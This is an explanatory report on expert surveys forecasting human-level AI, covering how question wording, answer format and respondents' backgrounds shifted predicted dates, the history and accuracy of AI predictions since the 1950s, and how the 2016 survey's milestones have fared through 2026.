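Fitting gamma curves to the answers distorts some people's views. In the 2023 repeat of the survey, AI Impacts found a respondent who gave HLMI or a similar milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the curve fitted to their answers gave it 99.98%. A gamma curve also can't assign any probability to "never", as Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Forecasting AI Progress*. Yet when AI Impacts replaced the gamma curves with ones that passed through every point, the average hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues combined the 2016 answers by a different method, taking the median shape and the median scale, and got 2058 instead of 2061. The way the answers were fitted and combined therefore explains very little of the spread in the 50% dates.

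Averaging the forecasts matters more for the 10% date. The median respondent who named years put a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 15 years away, and those who gave probabilities put the chance within ten years at only 1%. The average still reached 10% after nine years because a minority thought HLMI was quite likely to come soon. Scott Alexander noted on his blog, Slate Star Codex, that several respondents' curves were near 100% by 2035, while others were still at 20% or less in 2100.

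The survey also asked how soon after HLMI machines would be vastly better than people. The median respondent gave a 10% chance within two years and a 50% chance within thirty. The middle half of the two-year answers ranged from 1% to 25%. Machines that were vastly cheaper than people also counted as vastly better, so the definition was easier to meet than it sounds. Applying the two-step calculation used earlier for Müller and Bostrom's poll gives about a 17% chance that superintelligence exists by 2060, a little below the 22% for that poll's most-cited researchers.

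### All tasks or all occupations

The largest difference came from a change of wording that should hardly have mattered. For full automation of labour, the average forecast reached a 10% probability after 20 years and 50% after 122 years, in 2138. The 50% date for HLMI was 77 years earlier.

The order is the wrong way round. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation too. Full automation should then come no later than HLMI. The median answers, before any curve-fitting, show the same reversal:

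| | HLMI (all tasks) | Full automation (all occupations) |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 15 | 50 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 40 | 90 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 100 | 200 |
| Chance within 10 years | 1% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 10% | 0.01% |

As Grace (2017), in *Some survey results!*, remarked, the two wordings put the chance within twenty years a thousandfold apart.

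The two questions differed in what came before them and in their instructions, as well as in the words "tasks" and "occupations". People asked about full automation first estimated when four particular jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, would be automated. They then thought of an existing occupation that would be among the last to be automated, so they had a hard case in mind when they reached the main question. People asked about HLMI had no such preliminary questions, and only they were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

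Grace, Stewart and colleagues suggest further explanations. Respondents may have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or thought about when employers would adopt the machines, though they were told not to. The researchers say they do not know which is right. The gap was again more than sixty years when the survey was repeated in 2022 and 2023, so it was not a fluke of the small 2016 sample.

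The hard-case explanation seems the most natural, but it doesn't show which answer is better. Thinking through a surgeon's day may reveal obstacles that people miss when the question is abstract, or it may make them focus on the obstacles and overlook what might remove them.

### Naming a year or naming a probability

People also gave later forecasts when the survey supplied the years and asked for probabilities. Those who named a year for a 50% chance of HLMI gave a median answer of 40 years away. Those who were asked about the chance within 40 years put it at 30%. If the two groups had held the same views and answered consistently, that chance would have been 50%.

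The same thing happened with single jobs. Respondents asked to name years gave machines an even chance of matching surgeons within 30 years, but those asked for probabilities did not reach 50% until 50 years out. Grace had seen the effect earlier in trials with online workers, so it isn't limited to AI researchers. One plausible reason is that people asked when the chance will reach 50% have to assume that it eventually will, while people given a year can answer 1%.

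Grace and colleagues estimated the size of the effect with a regression, which separates the influence of several factors on the answers. Asking experts to name years rather than give probabilities made their forecasts about 29% shorter, other things being equal. Zhang and colleagues found the same effect in a 2019 survey. They report that forecasts were 57% shorter, but their coefficient of −0.57 is on a logarithmic scale and corresponds to about 43%.

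Psychologists had noticed this difference before but had not settled which format gives more accurate forecasts, so Grace and colleagues gave the two equal weight. The polls from before 2016 that asked for 10%, 50% and 90% dates all had people name years, which is the format that produces earlier dates. A fair comparison with those polls therefore uses the median answer of 40 years, or 2056, rather than the better-known 2061.

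### Where the respondents had studied

The most striking difference between respondents was regional. The average forecast among those who took their first degree in Asia gave HLMI a 50% chance within 30 years, by 2046. Among those who took it in North America, the figure was 74 years, by 2090. The gap was slightly wider between China (28 years) and the United States (76 years), the two countries with the most respondents.

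In the regression, which also controlled for question format, gender, citations and seniority, North American forecasts were nearly three times as long as Asian ones, and European forecasts were about two-thirds longer than Asian ones. The headline year of 2061 therefore depends on who published at two conferences. It would have been about three decades later if they had all studied in North America.

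Forecasts for particular jobs did not follow a simple pattern:

| Years until a 50% chance of automation | Asia | North America |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10.2 | 10.6 |
| Retail salesperson | 10.0 | 20.2 |
| Surgeon | 31.4 | 41.0 |
| All occupations | 104.2 | 168.6 |

The two groups agreed almost exactly on when AI would be able to drive lorries, which researchers were already working on, but the North Americans expected it to take twice as long as the other group did to match shop assistants. Perhaps the groups had different ideas of what a shop assistant does. It is also unclear why forecasts differed by region. Many of those who had studied in Asia were by then living elsewhere, so present surroundings can't be the whole explanation, and respondents were not asked about beliefs or schooling that might account for the difference.

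Later surveys found the same tendency, but it was weaker. In 2019 people whose first degrees were from Asia again gave shorter forecasts than North Americans. Zhang and colleagues warn, however, that neither this result nor their result on question format remains statistically significant after correcting for the number of factors they tested. In 2023 the gap between Asia and everywhere else combined was 11 years.

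More obvious marks of expertise made no detectable difference. In 2016, neither how often a researcher had been cited nor the years since they started a doctorate predicted the date they gave for HLMI. The most eminent and experienced researchers were as divided as the rest, so listening only to them would not have settled the matter.

### A stricter definition and a different group of people

Grace said her team made the 2016 definition of HLMI stricter than Müller and Bostrom's partly because they feared people had taken the old one to mean a fairly low level of performance. She was surprised that her survey gave later dates than the earlier polls, since machine learning had advanced quickly since 2013, but the stricter definition made the result less surprising to her.

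The people surveyed had also changed. Alexander thought this was the likelier explanation because enthusiasts for general intelligence had carried so much weight in the earlier poll. The 2016 answer is 16 years later than that poll's combined year of 2040, but only six years later than the 2050 given by its most-cited researchers, who were probably more like the authors at NIPS and ICML. With more similar respondents, little of the gap is left for the definition to explain.

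Other surveys also suggest that respondents paid little attention to exactly how capable the machines had to be. Walsh's AI experts, who received the looser 2012 definition, gave 2061. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues asked new respondents about machines that could do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker. The combined forecast was 2060, two years later than the same method of combining answers had given for the stricter 2016 wording.

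One comparison suggests that the definition did matter. Zhang and colleagues repeated the strict question to people who had answered in 2016, and the 49 whose answers they could match now gave 2076, 16 years later than the new respondents gave for the easier target. But 49 people are few, and they may have differed from the new respondents in other ways. Respondents as a whole seem to have reacted strongly to a change of wording that should have made little difference, and only weakly to one that should have mattered much more.

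Enthusiasm could still have affected who replied in 2016. Grace and colleagues checked for response bias by looking up the public profiles of 399 randomly chosen non-respondents. These people averaged about 4,500 citations and 11.1 years in the field, compared with 2,700 citations and 8.6 years for respondents. The regional mix was similar. Neither citations nor years in the field predicted people's forecasts, so these differences probably had little effect on the results.

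The check could not cover interest in the subject, because public profiles don't show it. Of those who answered a question about it, 39% said they had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about when something like HLMI would arrive. Nobody knows the figure for those who ignored the email. Hiding the subject must have reduced the bias from differences in interest, since people could not easily refuse a survey for being about superintelligence before opening it.

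### Asking how far a field has come

Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far their subfields had come toward human-level ability in the past twenty years, and this question produced much later dates than direct questions about the future did. Hanson had been an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993. He writes in *AI Progress Estimate* that, at a conference in 2012, he estimated that work on probability in AI had covered 5–10% of the distance in twenty years. A few colleagues there with as much experience roughly agreed. He kept asking experts in other subfields until 2017.

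The calculation is short. If a field has covered a fraction f of the distance in n years and keeps up the same pace, the remaining time is:

years left = n × (1 − f) ÷ f

Hanson asked people to judge each field as they would have defined it twenty years earlier, because they might otherwise have picked out the areas that had since done well. The answers still varied widely. Boi Faltings said that programs for constraint satisfaction, such as fitting a timetable to a list of rules, had passed human level before the twenty years began. Thore Husfeldt put progress on explanations that people can understand at less than 0.5%.

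AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* works out what these answers imply. Taking human-level AI to arrive when the median subfield reaches human level, Hanson's experts put it in 2392. The 2016 survey included a similar question, with each person reporting on the time they had spent in their own area, and the same calculation gave 2056. This is also the year that respondents gave when asked directly, but the agreement hides a large difference between newcomers and veterans:

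| Respondents to the 2016 survey | People | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 10 years in their area | 69 | 2044 |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 2106 |
| At least 20 years | 8 | 2162 |

Seniority made no difference to the dates people gave for HLMI directly, but here it changes the answer by more than a century. Faster progress in recent years could produce this result even if everyone agreed on the facts. For example, if a field had 100 steps left in 1996 and completed 5 by 2011 and another 15 by 2016, 80 would remain. Someone who joined in 2011 would have seen three steps a year and would expect the rest to take about 27 years, while someone who joined in 1996 would have seen an average of one step a year and would expect them to take 80 years.

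Two-thirds of the 2016 respondents said that progress in their area had sped up. This favours the newcomers if the faster pace lasts, but if it was temporary, the veterans' longer view is the safer guide. Newcomers may also overrate the advances they have seen because they have nothing to compare them with.

Acceleration doesn't explain the whole gap, because even the answers of the eight veterans in the 2016 survey implied a date 230 years earlier than the answers of Hanson's group did. Hanson's sample of about fifteen people included researchers from fields such as reasoning by analogy, which hardly feature at machine-learning conferences and may have progressed more slowly.

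A deeper problem is that a percentage of the distance means little if progress compounds. Suppose someone with $1,000 wants $1 million, and her savings grow tenfold every twenty years. After the first twenty years she has $10,000, less than 1% of the way, and Hanson's formula estimates that she needs another 2,200 years, when she needs only forty. If an expert reports 5%, progress might be compounding like her savings, or 95% of the work might really remain, and we can't tell which from the answer alone.

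### Whether the average still carries information

After reading the survey of AI experts, Alexander concluded in 2017 that "everything they say contradicts each other and quite often themselves". He admired the survey, and disclosed that Grace was his girlfriend. He thought the answers conveyed "more than zero information", namely that researchers were very unsure. This was worth knowing because people kept telling him that no serious AI researcher saw any chance of human-level AI before 2050, while the survey had found dozens who were certain it would arrive by then.

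Different people answered the questions about tasks and occupations, so the contradiction is between two groups that should have agreed, not within any one person's answers. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), Alexander suggests that many respondents had worked on things like vision programs or robot arms for assembling cars, had no worked-out view about human-level AI, and made one up when asked. He compares them with the Americans in a 2010 poll who were more willing to let "gays" serve in the military than "homosexuals". The change of word swayed people without firm opinions, but those with firm opinions would not have noticed it.

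Other evidence supports him. In the 2019 survey, people who expected particular achievements early, such as a bestselling novel by a machine, were no more likely to expect HLMI early. If respondents had based their dates on a picture of how AI would develop, the two should have been correlated. Grace also found that more than half of those asked in 2016 thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical researcher about HLMI, which suggests that they had seldom compared dates with colleagues. But only 6% said they had given the timing very little thought, so not everyone can have been improvising.

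Averaging forecasts can cancel out errors, because some people guess too early and others too late. Grace and colleagues cite research showing that a combined forecast is often much more accurate than one from a randomly chosen forecaster. They add that progress in many technologies has been surprisingly regular over long periods, even where single breakthroughs were unpredictable, and that researchers who know these trends could use them in their forecasts.

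Averaging removes only the errors that differ from person to person. If a question leads everyone to make the same error, that error stays in the average no matter how many people answer. If HLMI and full automation are nearly the same event, at least one of their averages, 45 and 122 years, must be wrong by 38 years or more. Grace, Stewart and colleagues concede that effects this large are a reason not to treat even the combined answer to any one question as accurate.

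The average is more useful for comparing answers to the same question. The gap between Asian and North American respondents reflects a real difference in what the two groups believed, and any change when a later survey repeats the wording is also informative. As a date for the event itself, 2061 is much less reliable, and it should always be given with 2138.

AI Impacts looked at twenty articles that cited the 2023 repeat of the survey and found seven that gave a forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) or full automation. Six gave only the earlier date, for HLMI, and one gave both. To stop readers from picking whichever date suits them, AI Impacts recommends pooling the answers to the HLMI and full automation questions with equal weight and reporting a range of years.

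## What was known by 2015 about the accuracy of AI predictions

Human-level AI did not exist in 2015, so nobody could check forecasts of it against the true date. But people had published such forecasts since the 1950s, and some of the predicted dates had already passed. Researchers at Oxford, MIRI and AI Impacts studied this record to learn how far to trust newer forecasts. One of their best-known conclusions was that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, but this turned out to be based on a misread spreadsheet.

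### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 predictions

Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012) used a database that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had compiled for MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. The database held 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, and 95 of them gave a date for a machine with roughly human mental abilities.

Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, rounded down, the year by which a forecaster gave a 50% probability, and the median answer from a group of experts. A few people had dated only superintelligence or something short of human-level AI, and he left those dates unadjusted because there were about as many of one kind as of the other. Some cases required judgement, because "within thirty years" could mean a deadline thirty years away or a range with its midpoint at fifteen.

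The predicted dates were often fifty years apart, even among experts. Armstrong and Sotala found that the most common prediction was 16 to 25 years ahead, which accounted for 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert ones (39%). A common explanation is that a date about twenty years away makes a researcher's work sound relevant but is too distant to embarrass them during their career. Charts of how far ahead the predictions were looked almost identical for experts, non-experts, and 15 predictions that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that nobody seemed to be an expert on when AI would arrive.

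Psychological research had led them to expect this. Experts tend to judge well when they repeatedly face similar problems, can break them into parts and soon learn whether they were right. A weather forecaster finds out the next day, but someone who predicted in 1990 that AI would arrive in 2020 had to wait thirty years for a single answer.

Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished work that needs only effort and money from work that needs new ideas. Managers can usually estimate when a video game will be ready, but mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will prove a famous conjecture. Mathematicians at least know what they have to prove, whereas AI researchers did not know which ideas they were missing. Forecasts based on computing power assumed, often without argument, that effort would be enough.

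These are good reasons to expect poor forecasts, but they don't show how poor the forecasts will be. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) points out that experts predict some things very well, such as the results of chemical reactions and the existence of the Higgs boson. AI Impacts agreed that AI looked like one of the harder cases, but had not investigated how much less accurate predictions are in such cases.

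### The error about experts

In June 2015 AI Impacts warned that the comparison between experts and non-experts was in doubt. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace 2016) traced the problem to the published spreadsheet, which had no column for expertise. One column recorded how each person had reached their prediction, and some entries were labelled "expert authority". This apparently meant that the prediction relied on an expert's unexplained intuition, either the forecaster's own or somebody else's. The label appeared on 62 predictions, the same number that Armstrong and Sotala had attributed to experts.

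As a result, the journalist Brad Darrach counted as an expert and the AI researcher Marcus Hutter did not. Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and three others were in both groups, because they had given reasons on some occasions and not on others. Sotala (2016) confirmed the mistake and noted that Grace could find it only because he and Armstrong had published their data.

Armstrong then repeated the analysis with four groups that AI Impacts had defined by people's actual work:

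| Group | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Other people | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups' predicted dates differed after all, though Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". The difference does not show which group was right, because the AGI researchers' early dates could reflect either knowledge or optimism.

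Sotala maintained that experts were still poor at predicting AI. They disagreed widely, many of their past predictions had failed, and the error did not affect the psychological research. It also did not change the cluster at 16–25 years, because 34 of the 95 predictions fall there however one classifies the people who made them.

### Failed predictions and "always twenty years away"

The comparison with failed predictions had a separate flaw. Until AI arrives, only predictions that were too early can be marked wrong, and those with short timelines fail first. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* illustrates the problem with an imaginary set of forecasts, and a similar example follows. If one person predicts AI in ten years, another in twenty and a third in thirty, every year from 1980 to 2009, and there is still no AI at the start of 2010, then twenty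 of the ten-year predictions have failed, along with ten of the twenty-year predictions and none of the thirty-year ones. The failed predictions have shorter timelines on average than the full set, even though the mix of predictions was the same every year.

The failed predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's charts looked the same as the full set, so forecasters' habits probably changed, with fewer of the later forecasts predicting a long wait. Armstrong and Sotala concluded nearly the opposite, that recent forecasters were probably repeating the old mistakes.

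AI Impacts compared predictions made before and after 2000. The share of people expecting AI within any given number of years never differed between the two groups by more than about 15 percentage points, which could easily be chance. This gives some support to the old joke that AI is always twenty years away. But most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, so opinion had little time to change.

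Forecasters can keep predicting that AI is the same number of years away without ignoring the evidence. Suppose a researcher thinks AI depends on one breakthrough, which has a 3% chance of happening each year. The breakthrough then has a 50% chance of happening within about 23 years. If ten years pass without it and she has no reason to change the 3%, the wait is still about 23 years, so her forecast date moves back ten years without her contradicting herself.

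Muehlhauser worried about a milder version of the twenty-year rule. People with no idea when a technology will arrive might pick a date 10 to 50 years away, because an earlier date seems implausible without a clear path and a later one seems overconfident. Judging AI Impacts' chart by eye, he thought the median forecast had become about one year later with each calendar year. He suggested checking whether forecasts of space flight and self-driving cars had followed the same pattern.

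Another folk rule is that people predict that AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Kevin Kelly of *Wired* named it the Maes-Garreau law in 2007. Armstrong and Sotala tested it on 55 predictions for which they could estimate how long the forecaster would live. Of the predicted dates, 12 (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the rule were true, older people should also predict shorter waits. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports almost no relationship between age and predicted wait, with a correlation of −0.017.

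### The collection of about 1,300 predictions

In June 2015, AI Impacts' *Predictions of Human-Level AI Timelines* collected about 1,300 public predictions. Of these, 888 came from one informal online poll, most of the others came from surveys, and only 65 were individual statements.

Those 65 came from a cleaned version of the MIRI database, described in AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results entered as one person's view, and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years. It also added some missing predictions.

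AI Impacts also interpreted the statements differently from Armstrong. His method could assign dates fifty years apart to "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years", though the speakers probably meant much the same thing. AI Impacts instead recorded the earliest year by which a statement implied that AI was more likely than not. This gave a median of 2037 for all the statements, compared with 2030 under Armstrong's method.

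For predictions made since 2000, most groups had median dates between 2030 and 2055. Among individual statements, the median was 2033 for 13 AGI researchers, 2051 for 16 other AI researchers, 2030 for six futurists and 2101 for six people outside these groups. The overall median was 2042, close to the survey results.

AI Impacts thought that two kinds of selection had made the predicted dates too early. People with exciting predictions are more likely to publish them, which it estimated moved the median by less than a decade. It estimated a larger effect, around two decades, from optimistic groups such as AGI researchers. These estimates were rough and came from comparing groups with one another, because there was no true date to check the predictions against.

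The forecasters also had different events in mind. Alexander Kruel, whose interviews supplied many of the statements, had asked about machines "roughly as good as humans" at certain work. The AGI researcher Pei Wang took this to mean a machine that processes information on the same principles as a person, even if its abilities were different. Nils Nilsson changed the question to when AI could do around 80% of human jobs at least as well as people. AI Impacts knew about these differences only because the interviews had let the forecasters explain their answers.

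Many of the forecasters also knew one another. In a study of past forecasts, Muehlhauser (2016) found that about 70% of the 65 statements came from three narrow groups: five from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from futurists who had met largely through mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from Kruel's interviews in 2011 and 2012. He also counted 29 other statements, which would bring the total to 75 and the share down to about 61%. MIRI had close ties to the futurists and to the website that published most of the interviews. Muehlhauser thought that searchers with contacts in machine learning might have found quite different forecasts.

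### Early hype and Michie's poll

Early AI researchers have a reputation for wild optimism, which some of them deserved. Six statements from before 1980 remained in the database after the cleaning, and the waits in all six were shorter than the overall median of 30 years. The probability of this happening by chance is about 1 in 64. In 1962, the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would cause an explosion in science by 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994, give or take ten years.

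Muehlhauser dated the peak of AI hype to 1956–1973, but found that people often exaggerated its extent. In a 1970 *Life* article by Darrach, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky was quoted as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this, and the article carelessly called Alan Turing "Ronald". Another pioneer, Herbert Simon, did write in 1960 that machines would be capable of any human work within twenty years. But in the same passage he expected people to keep their greatest economic advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face, so it is unclear whether he meant anything like human-level AI.

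A poll from 1972 gives a very different picture from these quotations. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, published the results in 1973. The participants were 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, and 63 of them estimated when computers would show adult human intelligence. Armstrong, in *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, gives the counts:

| Years until human-level AI | Respondents |
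|---|---|
| 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 |
| 20 | 16 |
| 50 | 20 |
| More than 50 | 26 |

Almost three-quarters of respondents to Michie's 1972 survey chose an answer beyond twenty years. The median answer was fifty years, or 2022, a longer wait than in nearly all later surveys. In *Michie and overoptimism*, Grace (2015) concluded that researchers had not predicted "twenty years" every year since the field began.

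Michie's poll offered only coarse options, so someone who expected AI in 35 years had to choose between 20 and 50. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* adds that Michie explained little about the method and may not have run the poll himself. Still, the poll's 63 answers far outnumber the eleven other predictions from before 1980 in the original database. That database counted the whole poll as one prediction and apparently listed it twice. Readers who judged the period by its famous quotations or by the number of entries would have missed most of the opinions on record.

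Excitement about AI returned in the early 1980s, but Muehlhauser thought it was mainly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow jobs such as configuring computer orders. The database contained only three individual forecasts of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992, all extrapolated from computing power. The later collapse of the market for expert systems was therefore weak evidence about forecasts of human-level AI.

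### How far to discount the forecasts

The record in 2015 justified wide margins of error, because if predictions differ by a century, most of them must be wrong by decades. As AI Impacts noted, this does not show that the middle of the range is wrong. Nor does it show whether the middle is too early or too late. Someone relying on predictions by AGI researchers had grounds to add a decade or two. There was much less reason to add years to the dates from surveys of other researchers just because Simon and Good had been too optimistic.

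Credentials were not a reliable way to choose among forecasters. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) examined five well-known cases in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. They judged that the founders' proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth project would have looked like the most reliable estimate available, yet it was wildly inaccurate. Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider to the field, was much closer to the truth. Muehlhauser read Dreyfus's 1965 report and found its criticisms of the methods of the time largely correct, though that did not make Dreyfus right about every later approach. Volunteers who checked Kurzweil's earlier technology predictions found them surprisingly good, but his own scoring of them was very inaccurate.

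Grace (2015), in *Update on all the AI predictions*, looked for the forecasters' reasoning, found little, and thought that most had probably reported gut reactions. She did not trust the dates "a huge amount", but expected them to be somewhat informative, and there were few better sources. She wanted to know how accurate people had been about other new technologies. Muehlhauser cited a 2012 review suggesting that extrapolating measured trends usually worked better than expert judgement, though he put little weight on the trend in computing power. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, later reported that many old long-range forecasts on other subjects were too vague to score.

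## How the predictions that can be checked have turned out

In December 2026, a little over ten years after most of these forecasts were made, the surveys' 50% dates for human-level AI were still in the future, as were the years given by Shane Legg (2028) and Ray Kurzweil (2029), so those forecasts cannot be scored yet. Other predictions can be checked. In 2016 Grace and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers about 32 milestones, narrow achievements such as folding laundry or writing a good school essay, and the expected dates for most of them have passed. Several forecasters also said what would or would not happen within ten years, and some of the dates by which experts saw a 10% chance of human-level AI have also passed.

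### What counted as reaching a milestone

Grace and colleagues divided the milestones among their respondents, so that between 24 and 52 people judged each one. Respondents predicted when a task would become feasible, not when somebody would actually do it. According to the instructions that AI Impacts reproduces, a task counted as "feasible" if at least one of the richest labs could get it working within a year of deciding to try, whether or not any lab would want to. Success is therefore easier to establish than failure, because a working system proves that a task is feasible, but if no system exists, the labs may have been unable to build one or just not interested.

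The milestones as worded are also harder to meet than their short labels suggest. The StarCraft milestone required a program to beat the best human players at least half the time, given only a video of the screen. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the game's top league in 2019, but it got its information from the game's software instead of from video, and nobody showed that it could beat the best players half the time. The Go milestone limited the program to training on only as many games as the best players had played. Grace and colleagues estimated that Lee Sedol had played about 50,000 games, while AlphaGo, the program that beat him, had trained on perhaps a hundred million.

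Two people published scores for the milestones in 2023. Levermore (2023), a researcher at Rethink Priorities, judged that 10 of the 32 had been reached by February 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15. Alexander counted the same ten and added the school essay, which he credited to ChatGPT. He found that six milestones had come earlier than expected and six later, and called the experts' accuracy "mind-boggling". In his table, however, eight came later than expected, three of them by a year or less.

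The surveyed experts' combined forecast gave AI an even chance of writing a good school essay by about 2026. AI did so roughly three years earlier, so the forecast was still a good one. Alexander was most impressed by this prediction because he used the date 2023, which was exactly right, but that date comes from only half of the people asked. As with the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), some respondents named years and others gave probabilities for fixed dates. Those who named years put an even chance seven years away, in 2023. Those who gave probabilities put the chance at 25% within ten years and 50% within twenty, by 2036. Grace and colleagues combined the two groups and got 9.6 years, which gives the 2026 date.

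### Races, songs and mathematics since 2023

Several milestones that both retrospectives marked as unmet have since been reached or nearly reached. One was for a two-legged robot to beat the fastest human runners over five kilometres of city streets. In April 2025, 21 humanoid robots entered a half-marathon in Beijing and six finished (Mukherjee, 2026, *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans*). All six took more than two and a half hours, and operators had to guide them throughout, according to China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026). A year later, a robot steered itself round the course in 50 minutes 26 seconds, almost seven minutes faster than the human record of 57:20.

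That race was four times as long as the one in the survey, but the result still settles the question, because at its average pace the robot would cover five kilometres in just under twelve minutes, faster than any person has run the distance. Humanoids have also become faster over short distances. ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026) reports a time of 8.86 seconds, and Global Times' *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning'* (2026) gives Usain Bolt's human record as 9.58 seconds.

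The music milestone was for a machine to produce the complete recording of a song good enough to reach the American Top 40. The closest known case is "Rubberz", by the Los Angeles rapper Fenix Flexin. Stereogum's *Treblo Appears To Confirm Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Is The First AI-Generated Hot* (2026) reports that the song had reached number 58 on the Billboard Hot 100 by early August 2026. Treblo, which makes a music generator, had released a program to detect its own output, and the program rated the song "Very likely Treblo". Three days later, Catlin (2026) reported in *So, Uh, One of the Songs of the Summer* that, after months of denials, the artist had admitted using AI.

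Number 58 is outside the Top 40, but the combined forecast was for 2027, so it could still come true. The charts may soon be a worse test, however. ArtistDirect's *Major Record Labels Push Global Chart Rules to Exclude Unlicensed AI Music* (2026) describes a proposal by the three biggest record companies to admit only songs that people mainly created, using licensed tools. If chart compilers adopt it, a machine could write a song that is good enough for the Top 40 but not allowed on it. An AI-generated country song topped a Billboard sales chart in 2025, but that is weak evidence because a song needs only about a thousand sales to appear on that chart.

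It is even harder to tell whether a machine could write a New York Times bestseller, because authors have reason to hide the help they get. In autumn 2026 critics accused the Canadian author Thélyson Orélien of using AI to write his novel *C'était ça ou mourir*, and the book dropped out of the competition for the Goncourt Prize. Diario de Cultura's *La novela francesa acusada de ser escrita con IA aumenta sus ventas* (2026) reports that it then outsold the established bestsellers in France. The accusation is unproven, the comparison is with French bestsellers rather than the New York Times list, and the scandal probably sold many copies.

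The biggest surprises were in mathematics. The survey asked when AI would do as well as the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a notoriously hard contest for North American undergraduates, and the combined forecast was 2050. The respondents who named years did not expect even a 10% chance until 2031, fifteen years after the survey. In November 2025 Shao and colleagues at the Chinese lab DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that their model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 papers, on which the best human score was 90.

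For mathematical research, the milestone was to "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems that the top journals would publish, and to come up with those theorems, and the combined forecast was 2059. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day.

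AI has clearly far exceeded the difficulty the milestone called for, since any top journal would publish a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It also seems to produce such results routinely. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as solved in six months, during a wave of AI results, which was more than from 1992 to 2025.

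It is more doubtful that AI has met the "autonomously" part of the milestone. Alpöge says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Solving famous open problems also does not show that a machine can choose its own theorems, because people have already posed those problems. On a strict reading, the milestone is therefore not yet met. The forecast of 2059 was still far too late, since it would be off by nineteen years even if machines needed until 2040 to manage without any guidance.

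The table compares the combined forecasts for half of the milestones with what happened. Tasks marked "Not by 2023" had not become feasible by then, according to the two retrospectives, but some may have since.

| Milestone | Median years from 2016 | Implied date | Reached | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best people at new levels of Angry Birds | 3 | 2019 | Not by 2023 | Alexander |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 3.6 | 2020 | 2019 | Alexander |
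| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 5.6 | 2022 | Not by 2023 | Levermore |
| Beat the best StarCraft players from video | 6 | 2022 | Not by 2023 | Levermore |
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | 7.2 | 2023 | 2022 | Alexander |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place | 7.8 | 2024 | 2022 | Alexander |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 8.2 | 2024 | 2021 | Alexander |
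| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions | 8.4 | 2024 | Not by 2023 | Levermore |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 9.6 | 2026 | 2023 | Alexander |
| Explain a program's moves in a game to a layman | 10.2 | 2026 | 2022 | Alexander |
| Produce a Top 40 song | 11.4 | 2027 | Number 58 by August 2026 | Stereogum |
| Show a filmed scene from a new angle | 11.6 | 2028 | 2021 | Alexander |
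| Win a 5 km city race on two legs | 11.8 | 2028 | 2026, over a longer distance | China Today |
| Write a New York Times bestseller | 33 | 2049 | No confirmed case | Diario de Cultura |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 33.8 | 2050 | 2025 | Shao and colleagues |
| Prove publishable theorems routinely and autonomously | 43.4 | 2059 | 2026, but with human guidance | Understanding AI; djbinder |

### Judging the forecasts as a set

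Grace and colleagues reported that respondents expected 20 of the 32 milestones within ten years, meaning that the combined forecast gave each of those 20 at least a 50% chance by then. That is different from predicting that 20 milestones would be reached by mid-2026. If each of the 20 had a 60% chance and each of the other 12 had a 20% chance, the expected number reached would be 12 from the first group plus 2.4 from the second, or about 14.

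Among the survey respondents who gave probabilities, the median chance of success within ten years ranged from 1% for writing a bestseller to 90% for playing Angry Birds. The 32 medians add up to 12.9 expected successes. The respondents who named years were more optimistic. Drawing straight lines between their 10%, 50% and 90% dates gives about 18 expected successes.

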